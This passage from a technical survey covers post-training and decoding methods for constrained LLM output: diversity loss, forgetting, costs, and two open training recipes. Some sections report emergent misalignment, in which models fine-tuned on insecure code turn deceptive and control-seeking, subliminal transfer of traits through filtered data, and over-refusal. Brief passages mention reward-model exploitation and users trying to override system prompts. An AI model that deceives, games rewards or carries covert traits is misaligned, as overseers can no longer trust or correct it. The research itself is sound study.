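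$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ exaggerates the habits of the reference model. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the 3-to-1 ratio between the faithful descriptions becomes 9 to 1, and if $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, it becomes 27 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find a response more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability, and the estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. This preference for typical text need not be a bias, because two correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The estimates also don't show how much variety the effect removes, because they use log-probability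 per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

### Which stage of training narrows the output?

Rewards and labels can't be the whole explanation, because SFT uses neither. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used Ai2's Olmo 3 models, for which Ai2 also released the versions from each stage of training. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

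| Training route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think models learned to reason before answering by training on the output of just two teachers, and SFT caused most of their loss of variety. The Instruct route began from the Think model after SFT and added data from a wider range of sources, which raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. SFT can therefore raise or lower variety, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found. DPO then reduced variety more in the Instruct model, which had more of it at that point, than in the Think model.

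Some of this loss is welcome, because wrong answers add variety and training is meant to remove them. On IFEval, though, 83% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only responses that met the constraints. The models complied more often, but their compliant responses had become less varied. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38% of the drop remained.

The effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, though a judge model still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all the variety but won only about half their comparisons, so they kept it partly because they had not improved at writing stories. Switching off the reasoning step in the Think models did not restore the variety.

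### Getting variety back

Choosing preference pairs differently is one way to restore variety. DPO usually pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. In DivPO, a method from Lanchantin and colleagues, the preferred response is the most unusual of the high-scoring ones, and the rejected response is the least unusual of the low-scoring ones.

They tried it on a task with a hard constraint, in which each model had to invent a person and give a first name, city of birth and occupation as a JSON record. They sampled 10,000 records from each model, divided the number of distinct values in each field by the number of valid records, and averaged the results over the three fields. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the approximate number of distinct values per field.

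| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained with | Valid JSON | Distinct values per valid record | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| SFT | 99.6% | 17.4% | 1,740 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,030 |
| DPO, new pairs at every step | 99.99% | 8.5% | 850 |
| DivPO, new pairs at every step | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

By the paper's measure, every ordinary method reduced variety. But the untrained model wrote fewer than half as many valid records, which helped its score because a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. DPO with fixed pairs nearly doubled the number of distinct values, and only DPO with new pairs reduced it. Low variety is still a real problem, since GPT-4o's 10,000 records were all valid but contained only about 38 occupations. DivPO has a large lead, but this version favored rare values, which is almost exactly what the test counts.

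Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, found no such benefit on open-ended prompts. They suspect that the trained model's own responses are already too alike for any selection rule to help. When they asked one model ten times to invent a monster for an underground world, it described a translucent child spirit each time.

Their method, ReDiPO, also takes responses from the base model, from before instruction training, and has the instruct model rewrite them in its own style. It filters out unsafe and poor responses, then pairs responses of similar quality and prefers the one least like the rest. They counted the genuinely different answers among repeated samples:

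| Model | Different answers, before | DivPO | ReDiPO | IFEval, before | IFEval, ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 74.3 | 68.4 |

Two models remained about as compliant as before, while Llama's compliance score fell by 6 points. Training for variety probably didn't cause the drop, because plain DPO lowered Llama's score further, to 64.5. Each result comes from a single run.

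Verbalised sampling needs no training. The user asks the model for, say, five kettle descriptions with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, whereas a model asked for a distribution gives something closer to the range in its pre-training data. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from an ordinary prompt. With the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, poems from an ordinary prompt scored 20.8% for variety after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while verbalised sampling stayed near 30%. The base model scored 45.4%.

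Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities helped more with poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for a list with probabilities worked no better overall than asking for all possible answers. On simple questions, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 87% of the possibilities when the prompt asked for probabilities and 93% when it just asked for all possible answers.

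*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) changes the SFT data instead. Each training text contains a task description followed by many outputs from the same source, such as different people's answers to a survey question, in random order. The model can't predict exactly which output comes next, so it lowers its loss by matching the distribution of outputs.

When asked 100 times for something like a prime number or a make of car, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for Google's own instruction-tuned version. But it scored only 40.7 on IFEval, while Google's version scored 80.6. Sorensen and colleagues started from the pretrained model, which scored 43.6, so their training barely changed its ability to follow instructions. Their model would probably produce a wide range of descriptions of the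 kettle, many of them the wrong length.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO. They ran each method with dozens of settings so that they could compare models with the same score on the new task. Then they tested unrelated skills, including general knowledge, programming and instruction following (IFEval). GRPO left these skills nearly unchanged, but SFT damaged them, most of all after training on mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss in the unrelated skills.

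They attribute this to how far training moves the model from its starting point, measured as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ on prompts from the new task. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already writes, so among the many ways to solve a task, it tends to find one close to the model's existing behaviour. SFT trains the model towards whichever solution the examples show, even if it is far from what the model would have written.

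A toy experiment supports the explanation. A small network was shown handwritten digits and had to name any even digit if the one shown was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Many sets of labels were therefore correct, and the researchers calculated the one closest to what the network already tended to output. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. The choice of examples therefore matters more than the algorithm, and SFT on a model's own filtered responses should do less harm than SFT on a teacher's.

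Another group had attributed reinforcement learning's advantage to its use of failed attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a version that doesn't penalise failures, and the trained model also stayed close to the starting model.

KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy experiment and 71% in the language models. The 71% figure is the relevant one here, although the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes 96% as the general result.

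Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), however, write that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often comes with severe forgetting. For example, Tülu 3 became less helpful in general after Pyatkin and colleagues trained it with rewards from scripts. These results are consistent with the KL explanation, because a strong enough reward for odd text can still move a model far from where it started.

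Kaplan and colleagues' results with invented place names are harder to explain. In both versions of their experiment, the model had to learn a specific country for each unfamiliar place, so the divergence on the new task should have been about equal. Yet training on realistic names made the model forget far more about real places than training on random codes did. Forgetting seems to depend on what the new material resembles as well as on how much the model changes.

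### When a narrow lesson spreads

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code in reply to prompts that hadn't asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively on subjects unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did models trained on insecure code when the prompts gave an educational reason for it, so the prompts affected what the models learned from flawed code.

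*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found more misaligned behaviour on all six of its tests. Deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, and the score on the paper's own alignment benchmark worsened by 13.4. Among the open models it tested, those that started out better aligned deteriorated more. The paper acknowledges that these models may simply be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. A higher initial score also leaves more room for decline.

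The effect is much less reliable in open models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 models became misaligned consistently across repeated runs, with the effect concentrated in the largest. Stopping training early removed the misalignment in one model but only hid it in another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), however, calls the effect robust across model families, sizes and training methods. Differences in training data may explain part of the disagreement. The second paper cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things outright.

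According to one explanation, training produces a broad change more easily than a narrow one. A generally malicious model would also write insecure code, and pre-training text contains many examples of malice. A model that sabotages code but is otherwise decent would be a less stable solution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the question as open because each competing explanation rests on different data and models.

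These experiments give little reason to expect harm from training a model on honest 50-word product descriptions, which are very unlike insecure code. Descriptions that subtly mislead customers would be more similar to that code.

### Changing the prompt to limit the lesson

If an innocent reason in the prompt can prevent the damage, developers could add one on purpose. Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, do roughly this. Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that prompt, the models rarely showed the malicious behaviour.

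This may be because a model trained with the SFT loss learns little from a response it would have written anyway. A model that obeys the prompt is already likely to write bad code when the prompt is present, so training should do less to change the weights in ways that also affect its responses to other prompts. Wichers and colleagues (2025) make this argument mathematically and report that the more strongly a prompt brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it suppresses that behaviour when used in training. Developers can therefore compare candidate prompts without a training run for each.

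A developer with kettle descriptions full of invented details could add "make up extra features" to their prompts. Reverse preference optimisation similarly edits prompts so that a faulty response fits its instructions.

However, the model still learns the behaviour. Tan and colleagues could easily bring it back with the prompt "You are evil", and even a prompt about writing secure code had some effect. The persona paper cites a test in which the method made two of six models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour that the method was meant to prevent. It can also be hard to find a strong enough prompt, because a well-behaved model may refuse to act badly. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to produce misalignment before training. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

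### Traits that survive filtering

Filtering removes faults that a checker can see. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, passes on traits that it can't. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Give a teacher model a trait, for example with a system prompt that tells it to love cats.
2. Have it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
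3. Fine-tune a student on the answers.
4. Ask the student about animals.

The student can end up with the same preference for cats. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues filtered out 23% to 38% of the number data for breaking the required format and trained each student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. They also found the effect with code and written-out reasoning.

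Trait transfer appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same base model, although broad enough prompts can carry a trait between different models. Preference data can carry traits too. In one 2026 method, a model with a biased prompt only helps select existing preference pairs.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Transmission was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the full model. It also depended on details such as whether the test included the system prompt used in training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* mentions another group that found the effect only with LoRA but took that as a clue to the mechanism. Many developers use LoRA, so the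 risk is relevant to them even if the effect is limited to it.

It is also unclear how traits pass between models. One theory is that a model's last layer links certain words, so a teacher that favours "owl" also writes particular numbers more often. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites work in which traits were passed on without this link. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the effect brittle but finds that related traits are consistently passed on together. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, where each model in a chain trained the next, all seven traits mostly faded or held steady. In the few runs where a trait grew stronger, the writing got worse.

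A shop that trains a model on a teacher's product descriptions may therefore pass on other traits of the teacher, even if it checks the descriptions' word counts and facts. Using a teacher from a different model family lowers this risk, but according to the KL explanation, it may cause more forgetting because its text is less familiar to the model being trained.

### What decoding leaves alone

Decoding-time control can't cause forgetting, emergent misalignment or subliminal learning in the language model, because it doesn't change the model's weights. A trained controller can have faults of its own, but they affect the output only while the controller is running.

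Controlled decoding can still reduce variety. The controller starts from a distribution that earlier training may already have narrowed, and its search can narrow it further, as beam search probably did with Ctrl-G. Masking can also shift probability between valid answers. Unlike fine-tuning, a controller adds computation to every request after training, and it often needs token probabilities that commercial providers don't supply. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier methods of increasing variety, including special sampling rules, for similar reasons, and propose verbalised sampling, which works through the prompt alone.

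## What does each family cost, and how are they combined?

Training is expensive, but the developer pays for it once and it adds nothing to the price of a response. Decoding-time control costs little to set up and then makes every request more expensive. Which method is cheaper depends on the number of requests and how often the constraint changes.

The table's training figures come from *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its open models, and are for the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons before answering. The figures for learned controllers come from the tests of PPLM, GeDi and DExperts described earlier, and the time needed to change a mask comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024).

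| Method | Data | Training, in GPU-hours | Extra computing per response | Access needed | To change the constraint | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.25 million examples | 9,200 per run | None | Weights | New examples, new run | None |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | Up to 1,150 per run | None | Weights | New pairs, new run | None |
| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts with checks | 27,000, then 113,000 more | None | Weights | New checks, new run | None |
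| Mask | A formal rule | None | Almost none | Token probabilities | Seconds to a minute | Form only |
| Learned controller | Labelled texts or pairs | From a few minutes | 1.6 to 50 times the usual time | Token probabilities | New controller | None |
| Best-of-8 | Whatever the scorer needs | None beyond the scorer | Eight times the writing | Text only | New scorer | None |

(Some providers also fine-tune or mask their own models for customers, who then don't need the weights or the token probabilities.)

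Ai2 prices an H100 GPU at $2 an hour. At that rate, one SFT run cost about $18,000, and the team ran four to find the best learning rate. A DPO run cost at most $2,300. Reinforcement learning cost about $54,000, plus another $226,000 when the team continued it for three weeks. Most of that money went on generating responses, since 20 of the 28 machines only generated text. Song weighs this extra cost of on-policy data against cheap but off-policy pairs.

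These datasets also teach mathematics, programming and much else. Only about 356,000 of the SFT examples, 23,000 of the pairs and 30,000 of the reinforcement-learning prompts concern precise instructions. A developer with a few constraints can manage with less, as CRAB showed with 13,500 examples. More training doesn't always help. *Rufus-Air* used 832 machine-days for three passes through 9 million SFT examples, but the test scores stopped improving during the first pass.

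### When does training pay for itself?

Suppose a shop gets good kettle descriptions by sampling eight and keeping the best. It could instead fine-tune the model on a batch of those winners and then sample once. If training costs $C$, each response has $L$ tokens and each token costs $p$, training becomes cheaper after

$$N=\frac{C}{7\,L\,p}$$

requests, because best-of-8 writes seven extra responses each time.

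A description has about 70 tokens. In one of Ai2's speed tests, a machine with eight GPUs generated 2,949 tokens per second, which at $2 per GPU-hour is about $1.50 per million tokens. The seven extra descriptions therefore cost $0.000735. If training requires 10,000 fact sheets with eight descriptions each ($8), 80 GPU-hours for a few runs and tests ($160), and $5,000 for an engineer's time, the total is $5,168 and $N$ is about 7 million requests. Without the engineer's cost, $N$ would be about 229,000.

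Few shops will need 7 million descriptions, so this one should probably keep sampling. For a model that reasons at length, training becomes the cheaper option after far fewer requests. At 10,000 tokens per response, roughly what Ai2's reasoning models wrote during training, the extra sampling costs about $0.105 per request. Training is then cheaper after about 61,000 requests, even though the training data now costs $1,200 to write.

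The example favours best-of-8 by leaving out the cost of scoring. It also assumes that both methods comply equally often. If 30% of the model's descriptions comply and the scorer is perfect, best-of-8 succeeds 94% of the time, and the trained model would have to match that in a single attempt. But the shop could write descriptions one at a time and stop at the first that passes, which takes 3.1 attempts on average and moves the break-even point to about 23 million requests. Training also has to be repeated whenever the constraint changes, unless the training prompts already varied it.

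### Two open recipes

In practice developers rarely choose just one kind of training. Ai2 trained its reasoning model with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with scripts and a judge model:

| After | IFEval | IFBench | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2 (helpfulness) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.9 | 37.0 | 66.2 | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 | 70.7 | 78.6 | 65.3 |
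| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 89.0 | 47.6 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 | 78.1 | 69.1 | 83.6 |

DPO made the model slightly worse at following constraints. Its IFEval score fell by 3.3 points according to one table in *Olmo 3* and by 1.4 according to another. The way the team built its preference pairs may explain the drop. The chosen response always came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a version with 0.6 billion, so the smaller model's response was rejected even when it met every constraint.

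Ai2 kept the DPO stage because it helped with other skills. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, further SFT on the larger Qwen model's responses lowered the average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO with those responses as the chosen ones raised it to 72.9. So preference pairs can still improve a model even when training it to imitate the chosen responses makes it worse. Reinforcement learning brought the average to 74.1 when it followed DPO and 71.9 when it directly followed SFT. On IFEval, however, the two versions scored about the same (82.3 and 82.8).

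The longer run of reinforcement learning brought by far the largest gain on IFBench, but it also erased DPO's gain on AlpacaEval. The team had seen this trade-off before, when training a smaller model on constraints alone raised IFEval scores and lowered AlpacaEval scores. Mixing in chat prompts graded by a judge prevented most of the damage then, but evidently didn't over 2,300 steps.

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and has eight stages. The last column gives the change from the previous stage, except for SFT, which is compared with the finished model that GLM's developers released.

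| Stage | Data | Source of the training signal | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 million public examples | Imitation | IFEval +5.3, IFBench +24.2 |
| Reasoning | 121,000 problems | Answer checkers | Science questions (GPQA) +5.3 |
| Coding | 29,000 problems | Program tests | LiveCodeBench +7.3 |
| Instruction following | 14,000 prompts, 13,000 conversations | Scripts and a judge | IFEval +4.0, IFBench +14.0 |
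| General tool use | 2,000 tasks | Scripts | MCP-Atlas +7.8 |
| Coding agent | 4,000 tasks | Program tests | SWE-bench Verified +2.2 |
| Web search | 2,200 questions | A judge | BrowseComp +3.0 |
| Human preferences | 76,000 prompts | A reward model | Arena-Hard creative writing +14.4 |

Some gains didn't last. After the coding stage, the GPQA score fell from 73.5 to 67.9, cancelling the gain from the reasoning stage. It recovered to 71.1 after the instruction-following stage, or to 73.4 in a second measurement of the same model, so a difference of a couple of points may be noise. The coding agent's gain on SWE-bench had disappeared by the end, and the team didn't test in between to see which later stage removed it. Compliance held up better, with the finished model scoring 76.9 on IFBench, compared with 77.8 right after the stage that trained compliance.

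The reasoning stage also seems to help the model follow constraints. IFBench scores rose from 57.8 after SFT to 63.8 before the instruction-following stage began. That stage also worked better after reasoning than directly after SFT.

The two teams disagree about when to do preference training. Amazon's team does it last, because a reward model is easy to exploit and a short final stage gives the language model less time to learn how. Ai2's team does it before reinforcement learning, because DPO gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since DPO learns from fixed pairs and has no reward model to exploit. Neither team tested the other's order, and Amazon's team describes its own as one that worked, not as the best possible.

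### What commercial APIs add

Both recipes change only the weights. Providers add the mask when they serve the model. In August 2024, OpenAI began letting developers supply a schema, a formal list of a record's fields and the type of value each may hold. Training a new version of GPT-4o to follow complicated schemas brought it to 93% on OpenAI's own test, and adding a mask built from the schema's grammar raised the score to 100%. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* offers a similar guarantee for Claude, also through constrained decoding.

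OpenAI usually processes a new schema in less than ten seconds, and in a minute at most. Later requests reuse the result without extra delay. Anthropic keeps compiled schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, according to its *Strict tool use*.

Despite the guarantee, a response can break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches the token limit. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, says failures become rarer but more catastrophic, because a model that goes wrong can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

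The schema can also lead the model to invent values. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns that this may happen when the input doesn't fit the schema, and every field is required. If a kettle's fact sheet mentions no guarantee, the model still has to fill in the guarantee field. The shop can avoid this by allowing the value "null" and telling the model when to use it.

### Which method suits which constraint?

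**Exact syntax** calls for a mask, because training can't guarantee it. Researchers dispute whether masking lowers accuracy, so it is still sensible to train the model on the format and let it reason before it writes the record.

**Countable limits**, such as 50 words, suit reinforcement learning because scripts can check them at almost no cost. Both recipes made large gains this way. The trained model will still miss sometimes, so the shop should also count the words in each description and ask again if it misses the limit. A mask can enforce some limits directly, but it can't always be combined with training. For example, OpenAI supports a minimum and maximum number of items in a list, but not for models that a customer has fine-tuned.

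The reward should cover only what the response must do. When Amazon's team also rewarded optional qualities, with about ten criteria per prompt, the model learned to write long, repetitive responses aimed at satisfying as many criteria as possible.

**Tone and style** can't be checked by a script. A plain instruction is the easiest method to try, and by 2024 it often beat specialised controllers. If the tone should be the default for every response, preference data or a reward model can teach it, because people and judge models can compare two tones more easily than they can define one. The same reward model may not work for other constraints. Amazon's team kept prompts with complex constraints out of its last stage because the reward model couldn't grade them reliably.

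Researchers disagree about how well decoding-time control can steer tone. Zaib and Alhazmi consider it useful for words and length but too inflexible for tone, whereas GeDi matched the best trained systems on sentiment in Lorandi and Belz's tests. Both may be right, because positive or negative sentiment is a much simpler target than, say, the voice of a particular brand.

**Refusal of harmful requests** should be handled mainly in training. Whether a request is harmful depends on its meaning, so a list of forbidden tokens can't identify harmful requests, and the model has to refuse even when the user's prompt tells it not to. Ai2 used about 86,000 safety examples for SFT and 12,000 pairs for DPO, but the model's safety score rose most during the long run of reinforcement learning, which had no prompts specifically about safety. Perhaps the judge that graded general chat also rewarded sensible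 refusals.

Training on preference pairs of two similar refusals made Llama-3 refuse less often in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Too many refusals in the data can make a model refuse harmless requests, so Amazon's team reduced the number of conversations in which the right response was to decline. A mask must also leave the model a way to refuse, and OpenAI provides a separate field for this.

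**Rules that differ by user** belong in the prompt, because a separate training run for each customer would rarely be worth the money. Training can make the model better at following such prompts in general. In some of the conversations in *Rufus-Air*, a simulated user tries to get the model to ignore its system prompt, and the model earns a reward only if it keeps to that prompt. During that stage, the score on AdvancedIF, a test that includes system prompts, rose from 45.5 to 62.9. The model still failed more than a third of the prompts, so a rule that must never fail also needs a check outside the model.
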